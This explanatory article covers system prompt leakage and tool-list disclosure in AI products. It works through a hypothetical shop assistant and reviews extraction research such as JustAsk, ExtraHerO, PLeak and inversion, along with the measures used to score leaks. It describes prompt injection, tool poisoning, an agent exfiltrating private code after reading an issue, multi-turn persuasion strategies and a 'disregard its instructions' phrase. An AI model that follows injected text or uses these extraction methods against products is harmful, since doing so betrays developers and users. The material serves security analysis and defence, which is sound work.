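# Keeping an AI Product's Configuration Secret: Leaked Instructions and Disclosed Tool Lists

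## What an AI product's configuration contains and how the model reads it

Most AI products consist of a general language model that a company has set up for one job. A bank's chat assistant and a travel site's booking assistant may run on the same model but differ in the material each company puts around it. That material includes the *system prompt*, the instructions that the product's developer places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. It also includes the *tool list*, which describes every tool available in a session. A *tool* is a function outside the model, such as an order search or a refund, that the model can call. The system prompt and tool list together form the product's *configuration*. The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model that assembles its input, runs its tool calls and shows its output.

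Developers often want to keep the configuration private. How the system prompt and the tool list each reach the model strongly affects whether developers can do this, and whether a disclosed tool list is a different weakness from a leaked system prompt.

System prompts usually contain instructions about tone and format, but some include more consequential details. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a list of security risks that the non-profit OWASP maintains for software developers, describes a bank chatbot whose prompt includes a transaction limit of $5,000 a day for each user. Another example is a prompt that includes the admin role's permission to modify user records. OWASP also describes a prompt that contains the login details for a tool, and advises against this practice.

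### A shop's support assistant

An online shop might have a support assistant that serves customers on the website and staff in the back office. Its system prompt contains some rules about tone (keep answers short, apologise once, never joke about a late parcel) and an unpublished rule to refund orders under £25 without asking for the goods back. The shop has this rule because collecting a cheap item, such as a mug, costs more than the item is worth. It would prefer to keep the rule private, since customers who knew about it could claim a refund on every small order.

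The assistant has twelve tools. Customers need four of them: `find_order`, `track_parcel`, `start_return` and `request_refund`. Staff need all twelve. The other eight approve refunds, cancel orders, change delivery addresses, apply discounts, show a customer's history, add notes to an account, flag suspected fraud and link accounts. The last of these, `link_accounts`, finds accounts that belong to the same person by comparing payment cards, addresses and devices. The shop has never told its customers that it does this.

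In the simplest build, the harness gives the model all twelve tool definitions in every session, regardless of the user. A small team would probably ship that version first. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* recommends a soft limit of fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn, so the team has no strong reason to split the list for accuracy alone.

### What a tool definition holds

The model never receives a tool itself. It receives a *tool definition*, which gives the tool's name, a description and a schema of its parameters. The definition of the order search might look like this:

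```json
{
  "name": "find_order",
  "description": "Look up one order by its number. Use this when a customer asks where an order is or what it contains. Returns the items, the price paid and the delivery status.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "The number in the confirmation email, e.g. 48213"
      }
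    },
    "required": ["order_number"]
  }
}
```

The name is the string the model has to produce to request the tool. The parameters follow JSON Schema, a standard notation for the fields that data must or may contain. Here the only field is an order number, which the model has to supply. OpenAI calls this part `parameters` and Anthropic calls it `input_schema`, but the content is much the same.

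Most of the information about a tool is usually in its description. Anthropic's *Define tools*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, advises explaining in detail what the tool does, when to use it and how it behaves. OpenAI suggests checking whether an intern could use the function correctly with only the text that the model gets, and adding the answers to any questions the intern would have. By that standard, a good description of `link_accounts` explains which details the tool compares and when staff should suspect a duplicate. OpenAI also advises developers to state in the system prompt when to use each function and when not to, so a tool's name can easily appear in both the system prompt and the tool definitions.

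A tool's definition does not include the code that runs the tool. Hugging Face's *Tool use* documents an open-source library that can build a definition from a Python function. The library takes the function's name, its arguments and their types, and the explanatory note at the top, but ignores the code inside. The definition can also omit some values. If the shop's software already knows which order a customer is looking at, OpenAI advises giving the refund tool no order-number parameter and letting the code fill in the number.

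### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks about order 48213, which is late. The harness sends the model the system prompt, the twelve tool definitions, any earlier messages in the chat and the customer's new message, all together.

A language model takes a sequence of *tokens*, which are numbered pieces of text, and predicts what comes next. In an example from Mistral AI, a French model developer, the words "Hello, how are" become the numbers 432, 523 and 87, and the model predicts 75, which stands for "you". A *chat template* converts everything the harness has collected into one such sequence. It joins the messages and adds control tokens, special markers that show where the system prompt stops and the customer's message starts. These markers are conventions that vary between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, the two models in Hugging Face's *Chat templates*,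 descend from the same base model but use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the wrong ones.

Tool definitions go into this sequence too, close to the system prompt. OpenAI's software inserts them into the system message, in a syntax the model was trained on, and the company bills the developer for them as input tokens. Anthropic's software builds one long system prompt, which begins with a statement that tools are available and formatting instructions, followed by the definitions and then the developer's own system prompt. OpenAI has published a rendered example of harmony, the format for its open-weight gpt-oss models. In that example, a single developer message contains a rule to answer in riddles under the heading "Instructions", then a location tool and a weather tool under "Tools", with their descriptions as comments. The user's question about the weather comes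 directly after this message. Developers with very long lists can have OpenAI's newer models search for tools and load the definitions on demand, but a definition still has to enter the sequence before the model can use the tool.

From there the model generates new tokens, one after another. They may form an ordinary answer or a *tool call*, a short structured piece of text with a tool's name and its arguments. In this example, the tool is `find_order` and the argument is the order number 48213. A reply can contain both an answer and a tool call, as in Anthropic's sample, where a sentence about checking the weather precedes the call to the weather tool.

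Hugging Face notes that "a model cannot actually call the tool itself." The harness extracts the call from the model's output, may ask the user to confirm it, and runs the matching function against the shop's database. It then appends the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This second request contains the tool definitions, the original prompt, the tool call and its result, so the model processes the whole configuration twice to answer one question about a parcel. The model then generates either a sentence about where the parcel is or another tool call, in which case the harness repeats the process.

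Commercial harnesses follow the same pattern but add a lot to it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the harness of Codex, its coding agent, as the part that supplies the core loop and the logic for carrying out actions. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the harness also has to manage how much text the model receives and reuse earlier processing where it can, and OpenAI learned some of this from users' bug reports.

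The harness also controls what the screen shows. A customer of the shop sees the final sentence and perhaps a note that the assistant is looking something up. The customer normally doesn't see the system prompt, the tool definitions, the tool call or the raw database record.

### Tools from other companies

An AI product can also use tools that its developer didn't write. The *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open standard by which AI applications discover and call tools on separate servers. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 and the Linux Foundation now hosts it, according to Forkast's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. In a post on the July 2026 release, the maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month across the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Suppose the shop's courier runs an MCP server that provides `track_parcel`. The shop's application requests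 the server's tools and receives definitions written by the courier, again with a name, a description and an input schema. The application then merges the tools from all its servers into one registry for the model, intercepts each tool call and routes it to the right server, according to an overview for developers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The courier can change its definitions later, and its server can notify the application of the change. Users may not be told about any of this, although Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that applications make clear which tools they expose to the model.

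### Who might learn the configuration

The model reads one sequence containing the developer's instructions, a customer's message and the courier's tool description. Control tokens label some of this text, but the model can still follow an instruction that appears inside a message or a tool result. *Prompt injection* is text that exploits this to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. OWASP puts it first in its list of risks. An attacker may type it into the chat or leave it in a document that the assistant will retrieve later. Security researchers call the second method indirect prompt injection. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, describes an attack that the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A developer gives an AI agent access to both public and private projects.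 The attacker puts instructions in an issue, the site's form of bug report, and posts it on a public project. When the developer asks the agent to check the open issues, the agent follows those instructions, collects files from the private projects and publishes them in the public one.

A user is the obvious person who might learn the shop's configuration. Some are only curious about how the assistant works, while others want to know the refund rule. A user writes directly to the model, reads every answer, and can try again as often as the shop allows.

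An outsider can get text to the model without opening the chat. For instance, the customer histories that staff call up through the assistant include complaint emails, which anyone can write. The email's text then enters the model's input during an employee's session, with all twelve tools available. The outsider does not see that session, so to learn anything, they need the assistant to send or post something where they can read it, as the agent on GitHub did.

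The maker of a malicious tool can attack through the tool's definition. If the courier wanted to harm the shop, or if someone had broken into the courier's server, they could hide instructions in the description of `track_parcel`, which in the simple build enters the model's input in every session, even when nobody asks about a parcel. Beretta and colleagues call malicious instructions hidden in a tool's description or parameters *tool poisoning*. The tool's maker also receives whatever arguments the model fills in. Under a design principle in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), servers should get only the context they need and should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers. But the server's own definition sets which arguments the model fills in. When Beretta and colleagues tested a code-formatting tool whose definition asked for background "context",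 the coding assistant GitHub Copilot filled that argument with details of the user's files and a list of its available tools.

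## What counts as a leak and how leaks are measured

A customer who talks to the shop's assistant might learn the whole text of its system prompt, the gist of it, or only that the shop doesn't want cheap items back. Researchers have called all of these leaks, so a leakage rate means little unless you know what they counted.

### Four grades of prompt leakage

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines leakage as the unauthorised reconstruction of protected instructions from a model's outputs. The reconstruction may match the original word for word, nearly match it, or only have the same meaning, and the attacker may need one question or many.

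*Verbatim leakage* reveals the prompt's exact wording, which for the shop means its sentences about tone, late parcels and refunds. A competitor could paste them into a rival product, and if a developer had left a password in the prompt, the attacker could use it.

*Paraphrased leakage* reveals the content in other words, such as "it keeps answers short and lets you keep anything under £25". Unlike a password, a refund rule is just as useful to a customer when paraphrased.

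A *working copy* is a new prompt that makes a model behave like the shop's assistant. Its author may never have seen any of the original prompt. The copy may also lack the refund rule if its author never asked the assistant for a refund.

The weakest grade is *inference of a single rule from behaviour*. A customer might ask for refunds on ten orders at different prices, each in a separate conversation, and note which goods the shop wants back. If everything up to £24 needs no return and everything from £27 does, £25 is the obvious guess for the limit. Someone who could choose the prices could find a limit anywhere between £1 and £100, to the pound, in seven tries by halving the range each time.

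The refund rule has leaked in the sense that matters to the shop, because this customer can now claim on every small order. But the model followed its instructions without disclosing any of them, and a human employee applying the same rule would have revealed it just as fast. It seems best to say that the customer knows the rule but not the prompt. The customer's version of the rule also has gaps. If all ten orders came from one account, the customer can't tell whether the shop treats new accounts or frequent claimants differently.

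### Secrets that show in unrelated answers

Customers can easily infer the refund rule because they see the assistant apply it. Two experiments found that a model can also give away information unrelated to the task.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then saw two stories and picked the one written with a given word, so guessing would succeed half the time. The word never appeared in a story, yet the second model was right up to 79% of the time. One model whose secret was "violin" wrote about a slender stringed instrument. Telling the writing models to avoid every association with the word mostly reversed the effect. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy fell from 78% to 25%, so always choosing the other story would have been right 75% of the time. Short jokes leaked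 nothing, since several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) hid numbers in the system prompts of eight commercial models. None of 160 direct requests revealed a number. The researchers then gave the models harmless tasks and trained a small model to predict the secret digits from the answers. In the best configurations, it recovered every two-digit secret in the test set from two of the eight models, and 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to the models avoiding the value they have to protect, which leaves a pattern in the answers.

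The shop's £25 limit is a two-digit number, but to recover it this way the attacker has to know its length and collect many answers from the same model in advance. The prompt also has to single out the value as confidential. According to Fairoze and colleagues, a general instruction to be discreet gives the decoder nothing to read. A parcel update also leaves the model fewer choices than a story does, so it probably carries less of this signal. Both experiments matter most for how leaks are measured. A search for the secret word would have found nothing in Holtzman and West's stories, although some of them described the secret plainly in other words. Fairoze and colleagues argue that even a judge that accepts paraphrase would conclude that the hidden numbers had not leaked.

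### Scoring a recovered prompt

In most studies, an attacker obtains a text and claims it is the system prompt. The strictest test is whether the two are identical. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) counts an exact match when the response equals the prompt, and a substring match when the response contains it. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) requires every sentence of the prompt to appear exactly in the attacker's guess. Even a changed capital letter fails that test, so the paper adds an approximate one based on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap.

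ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing its length by the length of the original gives recall, R, and dividing it by the length of the recovered text gives precision, P. The 2023 paper uses only recall and counts a recall of 90% or more as a successful extraction. Other studies combine the two as 2PR/(P + R).

Word overlap misses paraphrase, so later studies added measures of meaning. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. *PromptKeeper* (2024) reports word overlap, phrase overlap and embedding similarity. *PSM* (2025) keeps the 0.9 threshold for ROUGE-L recall and adds a language model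 as judge, which scores the recovered text 1 if it paraphrases the original and 0 if it loses some of the meaning.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, present an extraction attack named ExtraHerO and show how badly word overlap can fail as a measure of leakage. In one example, the original instruction says an agent should look in the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One candidate copies the sentence but changes "should" to "must" and puts "refuse to" before each of the three verbs. The other faithfully paraphrases the instruction in a different format, telling the agent to retrieve future appointments and give a short overview of the schedule.

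| Recovered text | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite meaning, same words | 59.11 | 84.00 | 93.79 | 96.72 |
| Same meaning, other words | 2.54 | 27.27 | 25.30 | 86.53 |

The score of 84.00 can be reproduced by counting words. If "user's" counts as two words, the original has 22 words and the refusing version has 28. The refusing version contains all of the original's words in order except "should", so they share 21. Precision is therefore 21/28, recall is 21/22, and the combined score is 0.84. Recall alone is 95%, so the refusing version would pass the 90% test as a successful extraction.

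Instructions are especially prone to this problem because one small word can reverse them. If "never" is added to the front of the shop's refund rule, nearly all the words still match. Embeddings don't reliably solve the problem either. BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, also scores the refusing version higher.

Li and colleagues prefer two other measures, embedding similarity between whole sentences and *structural keyword matching*. In the second, a language model lists the distinctive terms in the true prompt (the assistant's name and role, its subject terms, its constraints, and the names of its functions and parameters), and the score is the share of those terms that appear in the recovered text. The paper gives neither score for the two calendar texts, so the example shows a problem with word overlap but not that the other measures do better. The refusing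 version still mentions the calendar, the meetings and the summary, so a plain keyword count might well score it higher too.

### What a similarity score is worth

In practice, similarity scores also start well above zero. Li and colleagues ran six attacks against GPT-4o with 150 different system prompts. One attack, output2prompt, reconstructs a prompt from the model's answers to a few fixed questions. Its reconstructions averaged 41.01% on sentence similarity but contained only 0.34% of the keywords. A text with almost nothing specific from the prompt still scores about 41%, presumably because any two descriptions of a helpful assistant resemble each other. ExtraHerO reached 75.07% on sentence similarity and 30.89% on keywords. Reading 41% as nearly half the prompt would understate ExtraHerO's lead in similarity.

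The similarity score possible without a leak also varies with the material. When the same researchers attacked agents that operate phones, browsers and desktop computers, one older method scored 74.38% on sentence similarity against a phone agent without recovering a single keyword. A reported similarity of 74% could therefore mean a substantial leak or none at all.

Keyword matching also has a flaw, because it measures only recall. One of the 150 prompts sets up a stock-control assistant for a warehouse, with three functions and a rule about what to do when fewer than ten units remain. ExtraHerO's version contains all the keywords and scores 100. It also lists duties that aren't in the original, including supplier reliability, stock rotation and regulatory compliance. These additions don't lower its score, although a reader who had only the recovered text couldn't tell them from the real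 instructions.

Researchers judge a working copy by its *likeness of behaviour* to the original. Li and colleagues put the same ten questions to a model with the original prompt and to one with the recovered prompt, then measured how similar the answers were. The questions were general enough to suit every assistant, such as who it is, how it would approach a task, and how it would respond to an unsafe request. A copy of the shop's assistant could do well on all ten without the refund rule, since no question mentions a refund. For agents, they also checked how many of the original's actions the copy took. Most of the older attacks produced copies whose text resembled the original's but whose actions almost never matched, so comparing actions is the harder test.

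Their last measure is how much a recovered prompt helps in a later attack. Prompt injection succeeded in 13.33% of attempts without a recovered prompt and in 76.67% with one recovered by ExtraHerO. But the two injections also differ in wording. The one without a recovered prompt tells the model to disregard its instructions, while the one with a recovered prompt asks the model to confirm that it has been told the text that follows. Even output2prompt's nearly empty reconstructions raised the rate to 40.67%, so much of the gain may come from the new wording rather than the recovered text.

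### Invented instructions and ground truth

All these scores require the true prompt for comparison. An outsider who attacks a real product doesn't have it, and the model's output is poor evidence of what the prompt contains. A language model predicts likely text, so a request for its instructions tends to produce something that looks like instructions, whether or not its input contains any. A plausible but invented account of this kind is called a *confabulation*. The shop's assistant might include a 30-day returns policy in its answer only because most shops have one.

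*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of confabulation that is easy to check. The researchers built JustAsk, a program that tries out extraction strategies by itself, and report that it succeeded against all 41 commercial models they tested. Eleven of those models named the wrong developer when describing themselves. Step3, from the Chinese company StepFun, claimed to come from StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI, depending on how JustAsk asked. The researchers attribute the errors to training data that contained other companies' model outputs. A false name doesn't prove that the rest of the account is false, but it shows that a model's fluent description of its own setup can be wrong.

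A claimed leak therefore needs *ground truth*, an independent record of the real prompt. Sometimes the developer has published it. xAI put the system prompt of its Grok model online, and JustAsk's version had an embedding similarity of 0.89 to it. The record can also be recovered from software that runs on the user's own computer. Other people had decompiled Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, recovering readable text from the distributed program, and JustAsk's account of one component scored 0.94 against that text. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks on agents' stored memories, took realistic prompts from leaked copies in circulation. It could check the Claude copy against Anthropic's official release notes, but it had no such source for Kimi and DeepSeek and used a generic prompt adapted from GPT's.

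Researchers can verify a leak most reliably when they planted the prompt themselves. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random code of 16 letters and digits in the system prompt, told each model to protect it, and counted a leak only when the exact code appeared in a reply. They obtained it from 296 of 363 models. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes, so no model could have guessed the right one. But the test did not count replies that encoded the code or gave half of it, and a success shows only that the model revealed a meaningless string at least once.

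When researchers don't know the true prompt, they check whether repeated extractions agree. Zheng and colleagues extracted each prompt several times, with the same strategy and with different ones, and averaged the embedding similarities between the results. They counted an average of 0.7 or more as a success. In tests where they knew the true prompt, agreement between extractions had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy.

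But agreement rules out only inventions that vary from one attempt to the next. If the shop's assistant makes up the 30-day policy because such policies are common, it will probably make it up again tomorrow, however the customer phrases the question. Six of the eleven models that named the wrong developer never gave the right one under any strategy. Zheng and colleagues' own example of a success has the same weakness. It compares two accounts in which a model calls itself helpful, safe and honest and says it declines harmful requests. The accounts score 0.891, but almost any assistant could have produced either one. The correlation of 0.94 comes from tests in which the model certainly had a prompt to disclose, so it doesn't resolve this problem. The results also depend on the cut-off, since all 41 models pass at 0.7 but only 46.3% pass at 0.85. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that for models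 without a public prompt their score measures agreement and not accuracy.

### Why a tool list is easier to score

Most of these difficulties disappear with a tool list, because a tool's name is either right or wrong. The shop's assistant has a tool named `link_accounts` but none named `merge_accounts`, however close the two are in meaning. If someone lists ten tools and nine are real, they have found nine of the shop's twelve and invented one. The shop can check this against its own list without an embedding, a judge or a threshold. Anyone can likewise check whether a reconstruction of the stock-control prompt has its three function names, but they have to decide how much the invented duties should count against it.

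An outsider without the list can test a claim by getting the assistant to use the tool. If a customer asks about order 48213 and the reply gives the correct items and price, the assistant must have some way to look up orders, because the model couldn't have guessed them. An invented tool has no function behind it, so the harness has nothing to run. Failure proves less than success, since a real tool can also fail when the user lacks permission or leaves out a parameter. The customer sees only the final reply, and a model may report a lookup that never took place, so a result the customer can verify is better evidence than the assistant's statement that the tool exists. Tool descriptions are harder to check because they are prose and, like a system prompt, can leak in paraphrase.

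## Why hidden instructions get out

The shop wants its assistant to apply the £25 refund rule without revealing it, but a simple argument suggests it can't count on this. The model has to read the system prompt to follow it, so its outputs depend on the prompt. The model may refuse to repeat the prompt, but it learned this tendency in training, and no access rule enforces it. An attacker can therefore retry and rephrase until a request succeeds. Most of this argument holds up well, but the step about retrying is the weakest, and experiments differ widely on how much of a prompt an attacker gets.

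### Reading, following and repeating

An instruction can change the model's answer only if it reaches the model. The shop could encrypt its system prompt in storage, but the harness would still have to decrypt it before every request. The only way around this is to leave the instruction out of the prompt. If the shop's refund software decided which goods to collect, the model could pass on each decision without receiving the £25 limit.

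Li and colleagues write the relation between prompt and output as

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

where x is the user's message, θ is the system prompt and y is what the user sees. The function f stands for whatever the harness does to the model's output before showing it. In an ordinary chat, f changes nothing. In an agent that operates a phone, f may discard the model's text and leave only taps and keystrokes.

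A system prompt θ is useful only if it changes the model's answers y, so those answers reveal part of the prompt to an attacker. They don't reveal all of it. "Keep answers short" and "be brief" lead to much the same answers, so an attacker couldn't tell which one the shop wrote, and a conversation about a late parcel shows little about refunds. To get the wording, the attacker needs the model to copy it. Language models copy well, and the shop relies on this whenever the assistant gives a customer a price from a database record. The system prompt is in the same sequence as that record, so the model can copy it too.

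The shop's database server can compare the customer's account with the order and reject every mismatch, whatever the customer types. The model makes no such check when asked to copy its prompt. Refusing is one possible continuation of the text, which training has made likely after requests that resemble the training examples. Zheng and colleagues sort their extraction strategies by two known reasons why such training fails. Some requests arrive in a format or framing that the training didn't cover, while others use ordinary persuasion to set the model's trained helpfulness against its trained caution.

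The researchers began by asking Claude Code for its own system prompt and for those of its subagents, the separate helpers it starts for tasks such as searching files. Claude Code immediately disclosed its own prompt, which was 6,973 tokens long, but the subagents refused to disclose theirs. The researchers then told Claude Code to use an extraction strategy on the subagents, and this time the subagents disclosed their prompts. A database with an access rule would have rejected both requests under that rule.

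### A hundred attempts

Most products choose each token partly at random, so an assistant can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Suppose that each attempt on the shop's assistant has a 2% chance of revealing the system prompt, and that attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance of success passes 50% at the 35th attempt. If the shop's developers cut the chance per attempt to 0.2%, an attacker has about an 18% chance of success with 100 attempts, but about 86% with 1,000.

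Real attempts aren't independent, which can help either the attacker or the shop. Imagine 100 ways of wording the request, of which two always work against the shop's assistant and 98 never do. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it 100 times has only a 2% chance of success, because every repeat gets the same result, while one who sends each wording once is certain to succeed. The 87% lies between these extremes, and a real attacker's chance depends on how much the attempts differ.

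Zheng and colleagues tested this on Claude Sonnet 4 with a system prompt they knew. For each method, they report the highest embedding similarity to the true prompt within a fixed number of attempts.

| Method | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, repeated | 0.801 | 0.800 | 0.801 |
| Strategies chosen at random | 0.713 | 0.757 | 0.867 |
| JustAsk, which learns from results | 0.756 | 0.867 | 0.889 |

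Repeating the plain request did not raise the score. Varying the strategy did, and JustAsk reached in five attempts the score that random choice reached in ten. With three attempts, though, the plain request scored higher than either. These results come from one model, so the exact figures matter less than the lack of improvement in the first row. An attacker who can only repeat the same request should expect a much smaller increase than the arithmetic implies.

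The attacker also has to recognise when an attempt has worked, which is hard if a hundred attempts produce several different versions of the prompt and the attacker has no true copy to compare them with.

*Rate limits*, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, slow this down. If the shop allows each account ten conversations a day, an attacker with a 2% chance per attempt has an 18% chance of succeeding on the first day and needs ten days to reach 87%. Ten accounts can reach 87% in one day, as can ten customers who share what they learn. A rate limit therefore mostly delays a leak, which helps more if the shop changes its refund rule often.

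Query limits are more effective against attacks that need many queries. Li and colleagues note that earlier automated attacks send requests in bursts, which makes them easy to detect and throttle. But a limit can't stop an attack that works on the first attempt, as JustAsk did against 85% of the 41 models tested, by its own measure of success.

### From handwritten requests to inversion

The earliest attackers wrote their requests by hand. Some asked for the instructions directly, while others asked the model to translate them or to continue a text that began like a system prompt. Researchers later collected such requests into catalogues, such as Raccoon, so that they could run the whole set against any model.

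PLeak, published in 2024, searches for an extraction query automatically instead of relying on handwritten ones. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*. The attacker gives a system prompt to a model of their own, adjusts a query until that model repeats the prompt, and then sends the query to the real target. The method's weakness is that a query optimised on one model may not work on another. When Xie and colleagues optimised queries on the older model Llama-2 and sent them to simulated coding agents running on newer models, the average similarity between the recovered text and the prompt was below 0.25 for every agent.

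In *inversion*, the attacker asks the product harmless questions and reconstructs the instructions from its ordinary answers. Because the attacker never asks for the prompt, the model has nothing to refuse. output2prompt, described earlier, uses a few fixed questions. In two later methods, PRSA and T-GPS, the attacker asks the assistant to introduce itself in detail. PRSA then imitates the style and subject of the answer, while T-GPS revises a draft prompt step by step.

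Li and colleagues ran these three inversion methods and two handwritten attacks on their 150 prompts. The inversion methods recovered between 0.34% and 10.38% of the prompts' distinctive keywords, while the handwritten attacks recovered 16.53% and 19.96%. Results for the handwritten attacks also varied much more from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. This suggests a direct request often gets nothing and occasionally gets most of the prompt. So outputs reveal a little fairly steadily because they depend on the prompt, and large leaks happen when the model copies the prompt into its output.

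Newer methods don't always beat older ones. Zheng and colleagues tried to extract a known prompt of 1,168 tokens with four methods, allowing each three attempts. Against DeepSeek V3, Raccoon's older, handwritten requests reached a similarity of 0.950, PLeak 0.766, JustAsk 0.752 and an inversion model 0.461. Against GPT-4o, JustAsk did best with 0.727, with Raccoon close behind at 0.701. The researchers emphasise how little JustAsk's score falls between the easiest target and the hardest, but an attacker facing DeepSeek V3 would still do better with Raccoon's requests. An attacker can also use both, and the researchers later added Raccoon's requests to JustAsk's own strategies.

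### What JustAsk recovered

JustAsk has 28 strategies, all designed by hand. Half are single messages and half are plans for a longer conversation, such as getting agreement to a small request before making a larger one. The program doesn't invent strategies. It learns which to use against each target, by giving every strategy a score:

score = r + √2 · √(ln N / n)

Here r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times JustAsk has used it on this target, and N is the total number of attempts across all strategies. The second term is large for strategies that JustAsk has hardly tried. After ten attempts, a strategy that worked once in two tries scores 2.02, while one that failed in its only try scores 2.15. JustAsk would therefore retry the failed strategy before the one that worked. Each target gets at most 20 attempts.

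Zheng and colleagues report extracting hidden instructions from all 41 models they tested. This took an average of 4.8 turns of conversation for the 12 models whose makers keep the weights private, 2.4 for the 23 models with public weights, and 1.3 for six versions modified by hobbyists and other outside developers. A single direct question was enough for 33 of the 41. The other eight, mainly from the GPT family, needed a planned conversation, which in one case ran to eleven turns. The researchers interpret this pattern as a sign that spending more on safety training makes models more resistant.

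Their own grading of the recovered text shows less success than "41 out of 41" suggests. They rate the extraction as verbatim for one model (2%), strong for 12 (29%) and weak for 28 (68%). The verbatim case is Grok, whose prompt xAI had published. A strong extraction contains specific rules and an order of priority between them. A weak one contains a basic identity and general guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. The shop would have lost nothing if its assistant had disclosed only that it was a shopping assistant and tried to be helpful.

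A more serious objection is that some of the prompts JustAsk recovered may be descriptions of a model's training rather than hidden instructions. JustAsk reached its targets through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from many companies. Someone who calls a model this way normally supplies the system prompt, so there may be no hidden prompt to recover unless the company hosting the model has added one. The content of the extractions fits this reading. Across the 41 models and five Claude Code agents, 96% of the recovered prompts mention avoiding harm, 91% helpfulness and 89% truthfulness. The researchers conclude that the industry has converged on the same principles, but a model trained on those principles might well describe itself this way even with an empty system prompt.

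For models with public weights, a control experiment could show whether JustAsk extracts real system prompts. A researcher could run such a model locally with no system prompt and let JustAsk attack it. If the result still passed the 0.7 threshold for success, a pass on the same model through OpenRouter would be very weak evidence that a real prompt had leaked.

The tests on finished products avoid most of this problem, because a product does have a configuration. Zheng and colleagues gave JustAsk 15 attempts at each of five assistants and measured how similar the result was to a reference prompt. Four are coding or command-line assistants, and the fifth, Perplexity Sonar, answers questions by searching the web.

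| Assistant | JustAsk | Raccoon | PLeak | Inversion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.872 | 0.919 | 0.856 | 0.573 |
| Codex CLI | 0.671 | 0.589 | 0.372 | 0.310 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.621 | 0.618 | 0.440 | 0.347 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.429 | 0.423 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.669 | 0.455 | 0.416 | 0.445 |

Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are open source, so the researchers could take their true prompts from the code. The paper's main text doesn't explain where the reference prompts for the three closed products came from. JustAsk scored between 0.62 and 0.68 on every product except Gemini CLI. Similarity scores start well above zero, so a score in that range may mean that the extracted prompt matches the real one's subject well but its rules poorly.

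Zheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude in their paper that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology", although the lay summary on its conference page says only that it might not be. The weaker wording fits their evidence better. The best evidence that models reveal exact text still comes from the random codes that Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini planted in system prompts.

### Longer prompts and narrower outputs

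A short planted code, though, is about the easiest thing to copy. Li and colleagues argue that most attacks look strong because researchers tested them on short prompts and let the attacker see the model's full output. They sorted 150 prompts into five levels of complexity. The simplest prompts describe a character in about 100 tokens. The next three levels add output formats or tools, then step-by-step logic, then defences, at lengths of about 250, 500 and 600 tokens. The top level is real commercial prompts, some longer than 4,000 tokens. When they ran an existing attack on each level, all five of their similarity measures fell gradually as the prompts became more complex.

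This result has two weaknesses. Several things change at once between levels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of the defences. The scores are also relative to the size of the prompt, so recovering 100 tokens counts as 100% of a 100-token prompt but only 2.5% of a 4,000-token one. A long prompt full of rules about tone might protect the refund rule a little, because the recovered text would be less likely to include it.

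The same researchers then had the model write out its reasoning, its tool calls and a final answer, but used a script to show the attacker only the final answer. Recovery of the hidden instructions fell again, most clearly when measured by similarity between whole sentences. Ordinary commercial harnesses already hide tool calls from customers, as the shop's does.

ExtraHerO is designed for these harder conditions. It starts with a generic outline of a system prompt, with parts such as role, tools, logic and output format, and tries to extract one part at a time. One model writes a query, a second compares the target's reply with the current draft and lists the gaps, and the next query targets those gaps. Later queries include the text already recovered, so each one looks like a continuation of the conversation. ExtraHerO stops when a few rounds in a row yield hardly any new words. If the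 replies keep adding many new words but the analysis of the gaps doesn't change, it treats the new text as probably made up and starts again from a different angle.

The researchers tested ExtraHerO on six agents that operate a screen. They put their query on a web page as visible text, so that the agent would read it while working and type a reply. The table shows sentence similarity for ExtraHerO, then the share of keywords recovered by ExtraHerO and by the best of five older attacks. All figures are percentages.

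| Agent | Works on | Similarity, ExtraHerO | Keywords, ExtraHerO | Keywords, best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | phone | 82.49 | 76.92 | 0.00 |
| AppAgent | phone | 82.50 | 33.33 | 6.67 |
| BrowserUse | web | 86.19 | 26.67 | 26.67 |
| SeeAct | web | 77.98 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| Agent-S | desktop | 86.80 | 34.62 | 8.70 |
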